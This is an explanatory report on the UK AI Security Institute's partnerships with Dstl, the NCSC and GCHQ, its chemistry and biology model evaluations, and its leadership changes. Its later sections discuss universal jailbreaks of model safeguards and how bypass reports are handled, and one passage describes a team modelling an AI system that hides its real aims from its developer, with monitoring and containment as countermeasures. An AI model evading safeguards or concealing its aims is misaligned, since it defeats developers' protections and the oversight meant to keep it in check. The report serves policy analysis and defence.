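The unit also increases the overlap with AISI since the launch. Both now study how AI can help attackers, and both build realistic environments to test this. The Turing's unit could take on questions too sensitive for most AISI researchers, or it could repeat some of AISI's work without AISI knowing. It is unclear from the advertisements whether AISI will receive the unit's findings.

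The Turing set up this unit during a wider change in its purpose. Since its creation in 2015, it had worked on health and the environment as well as defence. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary and the minister responsible for AISI, wrote to the Turing that "defence and national security projects should form a core" of its activities. He also called for stronger relationships with the intelligence community in the letter, which is quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025).

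Jean Innes, the Turing's chief executive, announced in September that she would step down, saying it was the "right time for new leadership". Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) linked her departure to political pressure for a defence focus. In October the Turing launched a research programme covering defence and national security, the environment, and health, as Horton (2025) reported in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*. Defence now had a guaranteed place in the Turing's plans, alongside civilian research.

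The Turing's next chief executive, George Williamson, had led His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which designs specialist equipment for national security, defence and law enforcement. HMGCC is separate from GCHQ, despite the similar name. It confirmed in May 2026 that Williamson had left to join the Turing.

The government launched LASR before Kyle's letter, and the Turing already had a defence programme, so LASR did not result from this change. But the change probably made LASR's work more central to the Turing, and Williamson's experience should make it easier for the Turing to work with secretive partners. The change may also make GCHQ less dependent on AISI. If the Turing can assemble a team with DV clearance, GCHQ will be able to take sensitive questions about AI to another research body outside the agencies.

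## The 2025 renaming and the partnership with Dstl

Dstl was one of ten partners listed when the government launched LASR in November 2024. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, named Dstl as a partner of AISI in its own right. He also announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

### What Kyle announced

According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

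The government described the partnership with Dstl in one sentence, stating that AISI would work with the laboratory "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI". It gave no budget, staff numbers or first project, and did not say whether the two bodies had signed an agreement.

Kyle was more specific about crime, saying that AISI would set up a criminal misuse team to do research jointly with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects would be how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. As a result, AISI described its approach to such images in December 2025 and, in early 2026, published a method for measuring how useful AI is for fraud and cybercrime.

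The promise about the NCSC was vaguer. AISI would build on the NCSC's expertise and work with LASR and "the national security community", a phrase that could cover GCHQ, MI5 and many other bodies.

The government also said AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle later explained that other parts of DSIT dealt with these matters, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination.

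Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later, ministers told both Houses that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

These statements are mostly right about the institute's largest projects but wrong about bias, a prominent subject of its early research. Not everyone at AISI later described the change as one of name only. The institute's new director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

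Under its narrower remit, AISI still studied some social questions, including how models persuade people and how people come to rely on them emotionally. It also remained interested in loss of control. The press release did not mention that risk, but Kyle raised it in a letter on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

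### What Dstl can offer

Dstl is one of the few places in Britain where scientists work with classified knowledge of past weapons programmes. AISI's own chemists and biologists mostly lack this knowledge.

According to *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, Dstl's article marking its 25th anniversary, the laboratory's scientists identified the nerve agent Novichok within days of the 2018 attack in Salisbury. They also identified epibatidine, a highly complex toxin, in the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Dstl oversaw the destruction of Britain's historic chemical weapons stockpile, completed in 2007. This work requires an understanding of how such weapons behave and what makes them hard to produce.

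Dstl's laboratories could be as useful as its knowledge. One way to check a model's instructions is to have someone follow them, but few university laboratories could safely do this with the most dangerous materials. Dstl already handles some of those materials for defensive research. Many of its scientists must also hold security clearances for their existing work, so AISI could show them sensitive results without vetting them first.

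Some of this work would be hard to contract out. Dstl says in its 2024 to 2025 annual report that sensitive work, and work that depends on cooperation with international partners, must sometimes stay in government. That cooperation might give AISI indirect access to what allied defence laboratories know.

It is less certain how much of Dstl's time AISI can get. Dstl provides services across government, but its main customer is the Ministry of Defence. Requests for its science go through what it calls a "single front door", partly to spot requests that do not fit defence priorities. A civilian institute that wants a few weeks of a chemist's time has to compete with the armed forces and support for Ukraine.

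In April 2025, soon after the Munich announcement, Dstl joined the National Armaments Director Group, a new part of the ministry that brings together the bodies responsible for military equipment, research and infrastructure. NAD Group's *National Armaments Director Group* lists Dstl in a branch called National Armaments Innovation. Dstl redesigned its internal structure to fit, and the group was fully established by April 2026, according to Markson's *Andy Start departs MoD after completing procurement restructure* (2026).

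The move was meant to help the ministry buy the right equipment and bring new science into use faster. It could make Dstl less available to civilian departments, but there is no public sign that AISI has lost any help as a result.

### The record of joint work since 2025

The strongest official statement about joint work is in Kyle's letter to Onwurah, which UK Parliament published. Kyle wrote that AISI's scientists and experts "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, and that AISI would "continue" to work with partners across government.

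On the same day, however, ministers told Parliament that AISI "will partner" with Dstl, as the press release also said. The collaboration may have begun before Munich, in which case Kyle was publicising an existing tie, or he may have described a plan to Onwurah as though it were already under way.

There is very little after that. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government had set a threshold of dangerous capability, including for chemical and biological weapons, that would trigger action. Narayan replied that such thresholds were a matter for the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. He said AISI worked with "a broad range of experts and leading AI companies", but did not mention Dstl.

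This division of responsibility suggests that Dstl might also use AISI's test results to advise its own ministry on how much help from a model is too much. The two bodies would not need to run experiments together for this. Whether Dstl does so is unknown.

Dstl has said just as little about the partnership. Two weeks after Munich, a defence minister, Maria Eagle, told Parliament how the laboratory had used AI over the previous year. Her answer, *Dstl* (Eagle, 2025), listed experiments with defence uses, trials with Australia and the United States, and a pilot of language models for Dstl's own staff, but did not mention AISI. The question was about Dstl's use of AI, not its tests of other people's models, so the omission proves little. The anniversary article's long list of achievements also omits AISI.

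AISI names the NCSC in the summaries of two blog posts published between September 2025 and October 2026, but does not name Dstl in any title or summary on its blog. In his review of 2025, Beaumont credited OpenAI and Anthropic as partners in AISI's biosecurity tests, and mentioned exercises with "national security partners" without naming them.

Shared authorship would be better evidence, because it shows that particular people worked together. AISI announced two papers on biological AI on 26 October 2026, and neither has an author from Dstl:

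- Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biology software from a published description. The best agents matched the original on selected functions of two tools, but none clearly reproduced the most complex one. The authors come from AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.
- Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied whether developers can make a biological model safer by removing data on viruses before training. This weakened the model's performance on viral proteins, but further training on the missing data restored it cheaply. Most of the authors come from AISI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the Broad Institute, an American research centre.

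AISI's job advertisement for *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, lists experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence as desirable, along with experience at health bodies, universities, AI companies and several other kinds of employer. Its advertisement for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* has the same list. Both posts require Developed Vetting. The Chem-Bio team expected to work more closely with the security services over the following year than ever before.

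AISI asked for the same clearance in an earlier advertisement from 2025, *Research Scientist*, but did not mention Dstl. The newer wording suggests that AISI values people who have worked at Dstl, but it does not show that the two bodies share a project.

AISI's staff also include weapons inspectors and former members of the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Such recruits could supply some of the expertise AISI would otherwise need from Dstl.

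A minister has told Parliament that AISI and Dstl work closely together, but neither body has published a joint paper, a budget or the name of anyone on secondment. Secrecy could explain much of this. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, and joint research on weapons would be among the last things it disclosed. Still, nobody outside government can tell whether the partnership is busy or consists of a few meetings a year.

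### How AISI tests models in chemistry and biology

AISI began this work well before Kyle announced the partnership, and by the end of 2024 it had published descriptions of its two main methods, question sets and long written tasks. Its latest overall figures are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it published in December 2025 and which covers models released up to that October.

The simplest tests are two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. The questions are open-ended, so a model cannot guess from a list of answers. They cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. AISI gives the same questions to human specialists and compares their scores with the models' scores.

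AISI also asks models to write complete protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, because a model can know a lot and still give poor guidance in the laboratory. Two AI models grade each protocol from 1 to 10 against a marking guide. A score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing and the protocol would not work. Researchers checked the grading by carrying out some of the protocols in a laboratory.

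Other questions test whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment. Some include photographs, because a beginner may not know how to describe a problem in words.

| Test | Specialists' average score | Results for the best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 60% above the specialists' score |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Behind biology, but catching up quickly |
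| Protocol writing | Not published | First workable protocols in late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting in words | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Almost 90% above the specialists' score |
| Troubleshooting with images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | First model to beat specialists in mid-2025 |

The percentages in the last column are relative. A model that scores 60% above the biologists' 38% gets about 61% of the marks, so even the best models still lost many marks in late 2025.

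AISI counted as specialists people with doctorates in chemistry or biology and professionals with equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy expert would not necessarily be good at fixing a failed experiment. AI models also mark many of the answers, and AISI acknowledges that it is still working out how to check their marking.

These tests compare models with experts, but the people of most concern are often not experts. AISI therefore also runs what it calls uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with a model than without one. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a demanding biology procedure, some with access to a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with the model (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

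Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so odds 4.7 times as high do not mean a success rate 4.7 times as high. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about 54% would have succeeded with the model. AISI has not published the actual success rates, so we can't calculate how many more people succeeded with the model.

AISI also found that beginners could complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second result is weak evidence that the model caused their success, since the most determined people may have asked more questions.

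An outside trial found weaker evidence that AI helps novices. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from activesite, describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from mid-2025. On the hardest measure, completing the full set of core tasks, the models gave no statistically significant advantage. The group with AI did better on 16 of the 17 smaller parts of the work compared, so the models may have given a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

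The trial deserves considerable weight. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which group had done better, and that independent judges assessed the results.

The two results are compatible, because AISI's 4.7 figure measures how well people write instructions and the trial measured how well they carry out the work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports a similar gap. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone in one study of tasks done entirely on a computer, but the evidence from laboratories was mixed. The intelligence assessment of October 2023 had also treated practical skill as a remaining barrier. But models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so these studies probably understate how much current ones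 can help a beginner.

AISI also tests models' safeguards, because a model's knowledge is dangerous only if people can get at it. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get round a model's refusals for a wide range of harmful requests. They took about 10 minutes to find one that worked for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. Despite this improvement, AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

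Kyle's letter gives Dstl some part in this work, since the tests measure "dual-use scientific capabilities". Its actual tasks can only be inferred. Dstl could use its knowledge of weapons programmes to help AISI choose which procedures to test and work out what a high score means in practice.

Dstl could plausibly also run laboratory checks for AISI. AISI has not said who carried out the protocols it validated. Its advertisement for a specialist in biological models refers to "external wet-lab collaborations" but names no laboratory. Dstl would be a natural choice for work with dangerous materials, but a university or a commercial laboratory could do the other checks.

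### The AI Now Institute's objection

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, is often critical of the AI industry. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that the partnership with Dstl "heralds" a turn by the British government towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Several large AI companies had recently announced plans to supply their models for such work.

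Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate the security dangers of military uses. She argued that frontier models have flaws that an adversary could exploit, and that an adversary might extract sensitive training data from them. But she feared that superficial tests would give the models a "clean chit" before they were ready, and she called for evaluators independent of partnerships with industry.

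The announcement gives little evidence that AISI itself was turning to military uses. The government said the partnership was meant to assess risks, and Kyle's letter narrowed this to dual-use science. Neither document gives AISI a role in building defence systems or approving them for use. In its published chemistry and biology tests, AISI checks whether a model could help someone cause harm, which a civilian government would want to know even if its armed forces never used AI.

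Dstl also had its own military AI programme before the announcement. According to Eagle, the lab had spent four years experimenting with defence uses and had helped write the ministry's guidance on dependable AI. The ministry could therefore adopt frontier models without involving AISI.

Khlaaf's reading has some basis, though. Knowledge of what a model can do for an attacker is also useful to a government that wants those abilities for itself, and AISI cannot control what Dstl does with the findings it receives. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government's national security agenda for AI would support the development of "AI-enabled defence and security capabilities", and described AISI's work as complementing that agenda. Dstl has since moved into the armaments group, which brings it closer to the people who buy weapons.

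Her point about independence is harder to answer. On the day it renamed AISI, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to explore uses of AI in public services and the wider economy. A separate team in DSIT, the Sovereign AI unit, made that agreement, but DSIT was then responsible for both the tests and the commercial relationship, and AISI depends on Anthropic's goodwill for early access to its models. Dstl does not depend on Anthropic in the same way, so its involvement could make the tests more independent of industry if its scientists are free to disagree with AISI and someone outside the two bodies can see when they do.

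## Joint NCSC advice on reporting safeguard weaknesses

AISI has published joint work with the NCSC, though not a joint paper with Dstl. The clearest example is AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, an article about how AI developers could collect reports of weaknesses in their safeguards. AISI dates it 2 September 2025 and lists it under its Red Team, the staff who attack models to find their flaws. The NCSC also published the article on its blog.

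Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* names the two authors as Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI. The joint advice shows that specialists from the two bodies were in contact and agreed on a text, which Keast-Butler's seat on the advisory board does not show. But the subject required no secret intelligence, so the advice is not evidence that AISI's researchers had seen any.

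### How organisations handle reports of software bugs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The person who finds one often has no connection to the organisation responsible. Finders who do not know whom to contact may give up or publish the flaw before anyone has fixed it. Vulnerability disclosure gives them a way to report it privately first.

The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* sets out a basic process for organisations that have none. They should publish a contact address or web form, and a policy explaining what finders may test. A report names the affected product, describes the flaw and lists the steps that reproduce it. Staff follow those steps to check that the flaw is real, then triage the report by judging how serious it is and how soon to act. Each report has a unique reference number and moves from "new" to "triaged" to "closed". Under the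 toolkit's sample policy, the organisation replies within five working days and aims to triage within ten.

The sample policy offers finders no money, unlike a bug bounty programme, which usually pays more for more serious flaws. The NCSC has practical experience of this work because it runs a reporting service for vulnerabilities in government systems. The security company NCC Group (2024) has helped sort and manage those reports since 2018.

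Some flaws affect several companies' products, so someone has to warn them all. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, has done this since 1988. It passes a report to every affected company and arranges an embargo, a limited period in which they can fix the flaw before anyone publishes it.

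### The advice to AI developers

Kate S and Kirk applied these ideas to jailbreaks, which they called "safeguard bypasses". Their article covers Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, which take reports, and Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which also reward them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounties of this kind, and the two authors broadly welcomed them. They thought such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release, encourage responsible disclosure, and let researchers practise their skills.

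Longpre and Appel (2025) had already presented similar proposals in March, on behalf of 34 researchers, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They wanted a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, bounties, and a central body to pass reports to every affected company. Kate S and Kirk added official backing and some practical advice.

The Institute and the NCSC recommended that a reporting programme have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Defining the scope is harder for AI than for most software, because whether an answer is a failure depends on what the developer meant to forbid. For example, a developer might accept only methods that work across many dangerous questions, and reject a report that a model was persuaded to swear.

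They also advised developers to review their own safeguards and deal with any weaknesses before launching a programme. Otherwise the first reports will mostly describe problems the developer could have found itself. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, with unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing an exchange with the model.

Kate S and Kirk warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, and that a developer needs sound basic security before starting a programme. They also pointed out that a programme does not in itself make a model safe.

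According to security journalist Mark Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the NCSC supplied its toolkit and its own research, while AISI drew on its evaluations of safeguards and on the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a public contest to make AI agents misbehave, which it had helped to run and judge.

The toolkit clearly influenced the advice, since it already recommended reference numbers and reproducible steps. AISI's influence is harder to trace because neither body has said who wrote which part. AISI probably had most to offer on scope, since contest judges have to decide what counts as a successful attack.

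Kate S and Kirk ended the article with questions for further research. They asked what other methods AI developers could borrow from cyber security, what rewards would attract participants, and how developers should handle the weaknesses reported to them. They also asked how companies could work together on attacks that carry over from one model to another, how to judge the severity of a jailbreak without knowing where people will use the model, and how public the programmes should be.

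### A report's path through a programme

Suppose a developer runs a reporting programme for its safeguards against biological misuse, and a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on a wide range of dangerous questions, which puts it within the programme's published scope. The researcher sends a private report with the full exchange, the exact model version, and the product or website where they used it.

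The system gives the report a number, and a member of staff repeats the steps. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so one failed attempt does not disprove the report. A method that works in 6 of 20 attempts is a real weakness, because an attacker can keep trying. Staff also check whether the weakness has already been reported.

A biologist then judges how much the answers would help someone cause harm. A method that produces only textbook facts is less urgent than one that produces workable instructions. The developer also considers how much skill the method takes, and whether its monitoring would catch the user first.

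Next, the developer chooses a fix and tests whether the original method and close variations on it still work. It then tells the researcher the result and closes the report. If other companies' models might have the same weakness, someone should warn those companies before the researcher publishes anything.

AISI has itself sent many reports of this kind, through private agreements with developers rather than public programmes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI. Some of these led OpenAI to change the engineering of its products, change how it enforced its policies, or give extra training to its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content.

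### How far a jailbreak resembles a software bug

OpenAI also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, found two more ordinary security bugs in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The bugs could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By contrast, its work with AISI on biological safeguards ran from May until at least August, with meetings about once a week. The comparison is rough because AISI sent many more reports than CAISI, but it suggests that safeguards can take much longer to strengthen than ordinary bugs take to fix.

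A programmer can often fix a software flaw by finding the faulty lines of code, changing them and checking the result, but a trained model's refusals depend on a vast number of parameters rather than on particular lines. Nobody can test every way of wording a request, so a developer may block one jailbreak and leave a reworded version working.

Software bugs can also come back in other forms. Pen Test Partners' *AI noise and the effect it’s having on vulnerability disclosure programs* discusses a case in which a thousand reported flaws would have had one underlying cause, and the developers needed to correct it everywhere. AI developers sometimes do something similar. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company simply patched some of the weaknesses the two institutes found, but restructured its safeguards after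 one universal jailbreak to deal with the whole class of attack.

Google is more sceptical, arguing that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy for jailbreaks because the fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both claims are plausible because they fit different kinds of safeguard. A developer can quickly update a filter that sits outside the model, but changing how the model itself responds usually takes further training.

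The comparison with software also depends on the kind of flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit AI evaluator issued in August 2026, treats universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in cyber or biological safeguards much like software vulnerabilities. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and wait no more than 60 days before publishing. It decides case by case about flaws such as flattery or manipulation, partly because there may be no feasible fix to wait for. This distinction is sensible, since an embargo is useful only if the developer can act before it ends.

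The comparison fits open-weight models poorly. A developer can release a safer version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, so publishing a jailbreak could help attackers for as long as those copies remain in use. Transluce allows itself to withhold dangerous details in these cases.

Even when a developer fixes a weakness and closes the report, it may only have made an attack harder. By the end of its work with OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and set off many automatic warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before that point, but it had switched off account bans for AISI's testers. Still, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025.

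Jailbreaks also spread differently from software bugs. When a bug is in a component that several products share, their makers can check which products contain it. A jailbreak can work on models from different companies that share no code, so someone has to try it on each model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that companies and other bodies that receive reports seldom pass them on. The finder then has to contact every affected developer separately.

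### What developers and researchers have done since

No developer appears to have publicly credited the article with a change to its programme. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of working with AISI ten days after the article, and AISI welcomed them in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. None of the three publications mentions the joint advice.

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only frontier developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any formal disclosure programmes they had. Both Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a personal interest in the subject. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit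 that tests models for developers and governments.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They choose who may take part, grade reports by criteria that participants cannot see, and require a non-disclosure agreement that still applies after the weakness is fixed. The NCSC toolkit advises organisations not to force finders to sign such agreements. That advice concerns ordinary software, and developers have a better reason for secrecy when a report could contain instructions for a weapon. But it is unclear whether the agreements let a researcher warn another company whose model has the same weakness, and this uncertainty makes it harder for companies to cooperate.

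Anthropic has been more open about cyber jailbreaks. In 2026 it set up a programme for its model Fable 5 that anyone can join without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants are not paid, but they may share their findings with other affected developers, and may publish them once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a framework for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The framework partly answers one of the questions Kate S and Kirk left open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly suspended access to the model days after its launch. They do not mention the British advice.

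Researchers have made more progress on sharing reports between companies. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers then built a form that can send one report to several developers and coordination bodies. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither AISI nor the NCSC was among the organisations, but the consultation ended in August 2025, just before the joint article appeared.

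HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, called on the British government to provide formal ways to disclose AI vulnerabilities and strong protection for researchers who act in good faith in its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026). HackerOne would probably gain business from such a policy, but researchers who don't sell bug bounty services have asked for much the same.

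The warning about the work of sorting reports now looks well founded. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that language models can find software flaws as well as almost any security researcher, and that the hard part is now deciding which reports are real. Valsorda received such reports while leading security for the Go programming language. Pen Test Partners describes small teams that cannot keep up, while people with important findings struggle to get their attention. Sorting reports could be even harder for a jailbreak programme, because staff may need to repeat each attack many times and ask a specialist to assess the answers.

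Companies also have less time to act on a report. In November, Anthropic cut its disclosure window for vulnerabilities from 90 days to 30 for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest, in response to the growing use of AI to find flaws (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A safeguard that needs retraining or a new design might not be ready that quickly.

Public programmes do not replace AISI's private testing. Anthropic found in 2025 that public bounties brought in many varied reports, while expert teams could uncover complex weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. Expert teams can also report weaknesses before a model's release, if the developer gives them access. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI would not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 in time to test it before launch.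 Any weakness AISI found later would be in a model already in use.

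## A GCHQ official as director, and the vetting of staff

Adam Beaumont, chief AI officer at GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025, the same month AISI and the NCSC published their joint advice. He returned to GCHQ after just under a year.

### Beaumont's term

The government does not seem to have announced the appointment. AISI confirmed it in October, after a news site asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By then Beaumont had been in the job for about a month.

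Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. His official biography, *Interim Director*, says that he ran an AI research laboratory, led during major terrorist incidents, and advised on security and defence in Whitehall and Washington. At GCHQ he studied threats from AI and worked to speed up its responsible adoption across "the community", which presumably means the intelligence agencies.

In a statement to Transformer, Beaumont said he wanted AISI to become a "lasting authority on AI security" that would help Britain and its partners for decades. He said nobody could know what AI would look like in 10 or 30 years, so the institute should "resist false certainty" and gather evidence that would let the government respond proportionately. He did not mention GCHQ or closer work with the intelligence agencies. The Star reported that when a reporter visited in May 2026, he named AI's imitation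 of human behaviour as a major fear. Intelligence agencies and many researchers with no interest in espionage share that concern.

He had limited room to change the institute's direction. His predecessor, founding director Oliver Ilott, had become DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025 and remained in charge of the institute in that more senior post. Ilott's biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists AISI among his responsibilities. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since AISI's first year, also stayed, although from August she was the Prime Minister's AI adviser too.

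AISI's publications during the year do not look like those of an intelligence agency's research arm. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered autonomous behaviour and the influence of models on people as well as cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the government's factsheet. In June 2026 AISI published a joint statement with Germany on AI safety and security. But the institute shared much of its other research only with certain companies and government agencies, so its publications may give a misleading picture of how staff spent their time.

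The change most relevant to the security ties was a new team. In *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an advertisement that closed in March 2026, AISI sought researchers to work out in detail how AI agents could cause harm. One suggested project was to model a case in which an AI system conceals its real aims while its developer uses it internally. The researchers would set out each step and assumption, identify the tests that would best show whether the danger was real, and then work out which countermeasures would still leave gaps.

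AISI wrote that the team would draw on expertise "only available within government", especially in the national security community. Intelligence and security staff would help assess countermeasures such as monitoring and containment. This makes sense, because their agencies have long experience of guarding against untrustworthy insiders. AISI was also bringing security expertise into its work on loss of control, which it had studied from the beginning. Beaumont may have had little to do with the idea. The hiring manager was Benjamin Hilton, and the team's adviser was Geoffrey Irving, who has served as AISI's chief scientist.

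### The succession

In June 2026 the government advertised for a permanent director, who would be paid up to £162,500 and expected to stay at least three years. AISI's *Director AISI* describes an organisation of about 200 people with two equal leaders. A chief research officer would lead on science, and the director on policy, national security and operations. The director would also handle the institute's relations with the national security community and act as a "trusted interlocutor on highly sensitive issues".

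Henry de Zoete became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported his appointment in August, and Beaumont's return to "a previous position at GCHQ". AISI thanked Beaumont for guiding it through rapid growth. By 7 September, parliamentarians were writing to de Zoete as director. In Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting.

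De Zoete came from politics and technology. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020 to 2024, and advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024. In that last role, he led preparations for the Bletchley summit and helped set up AISI. He had also founded Look After My Bills, a technology start-up.

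Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to his UK government biography, he had been at the institute since the Taskforce and had most recently helped run its Research Unit, setting research strategy and leading the technical teams. AISI's web page for its November letter to the Prime Minister calls de Zoete and Burnikell "AISI's Directors". It is unclear how this fits the arrangement in the June advertisement, in particular whether Burnikell has taken on the chief research officer's share of the leadership.

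Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Within about two months, AISI had lost its interim director and the technical leader who served alongside him.

### Two readings of the appointment

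Transformer wrote that Beaumont's arrival appeared to "cement" AISI's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its partnerships with British intelligence. In MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) went further, describing the appointment as a step towards security and defence and "away from safety", in line with changes at similar institutes abroad.

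Transformer's reading is the more plausible of the two. A former GCHQ official would know whom to call there, and could probably read material that many AISI staff could not. Hersey's claim that AISI was moving away from safety is harder to reconcile with the new team on agentic risk, or with the Alignment Project, which had made awards to more than 60 research teams by June 2026.

Another, more mundane explanation is that Ilott's promotion left a vacancy and the government needed someone senior who understood AI and could start quickly. Kyle's letter of February 2025, published by UK Parliament, shows that AISI had announced its security focus and its partnerships with Dstl, LASR and the NCSC seven months before Beaumont arrived. The appointment could therefore have resulted from that decision but cannot have caused it. If the government had wanted an intelligence official to run AISI permanently,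 it could have tried to keep Beaumont or hire another, but it chose one of the institute's founders.

The government had written national security into the permanent director's job before de Zoete took it, so whoever held the post would be responsible for the tie with the agencies, whatever their background. But the government did not ask for intelligence experience in the advertisement. The job required only SC, the clearance for SECRET material, and was open to British, Irish and many Commonwealth citizens. The government seems to have wanted a director who could deal with the agencies but did not have to come from one.

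Better evidence would be a breakdown of AISI's staff and spending by team for the year before Beaumont arrived, the year he was there and the year after he left. If AISI has made a lasting turn towards national security, the teams that serve the agencies should grow and more work should go unpublished, and this should continue under de Zoete. If Beaumont was mainly filling a gap, the figures should show no particular break in September 2025. It would also help to know whether DSIT asked GCHQ for a candidate or Beaumont put himself forward. None of this is public, but AISI publishes the clearance each job requires, and a rise in those requirements would suggest more secret work.

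### Clearance by team and date

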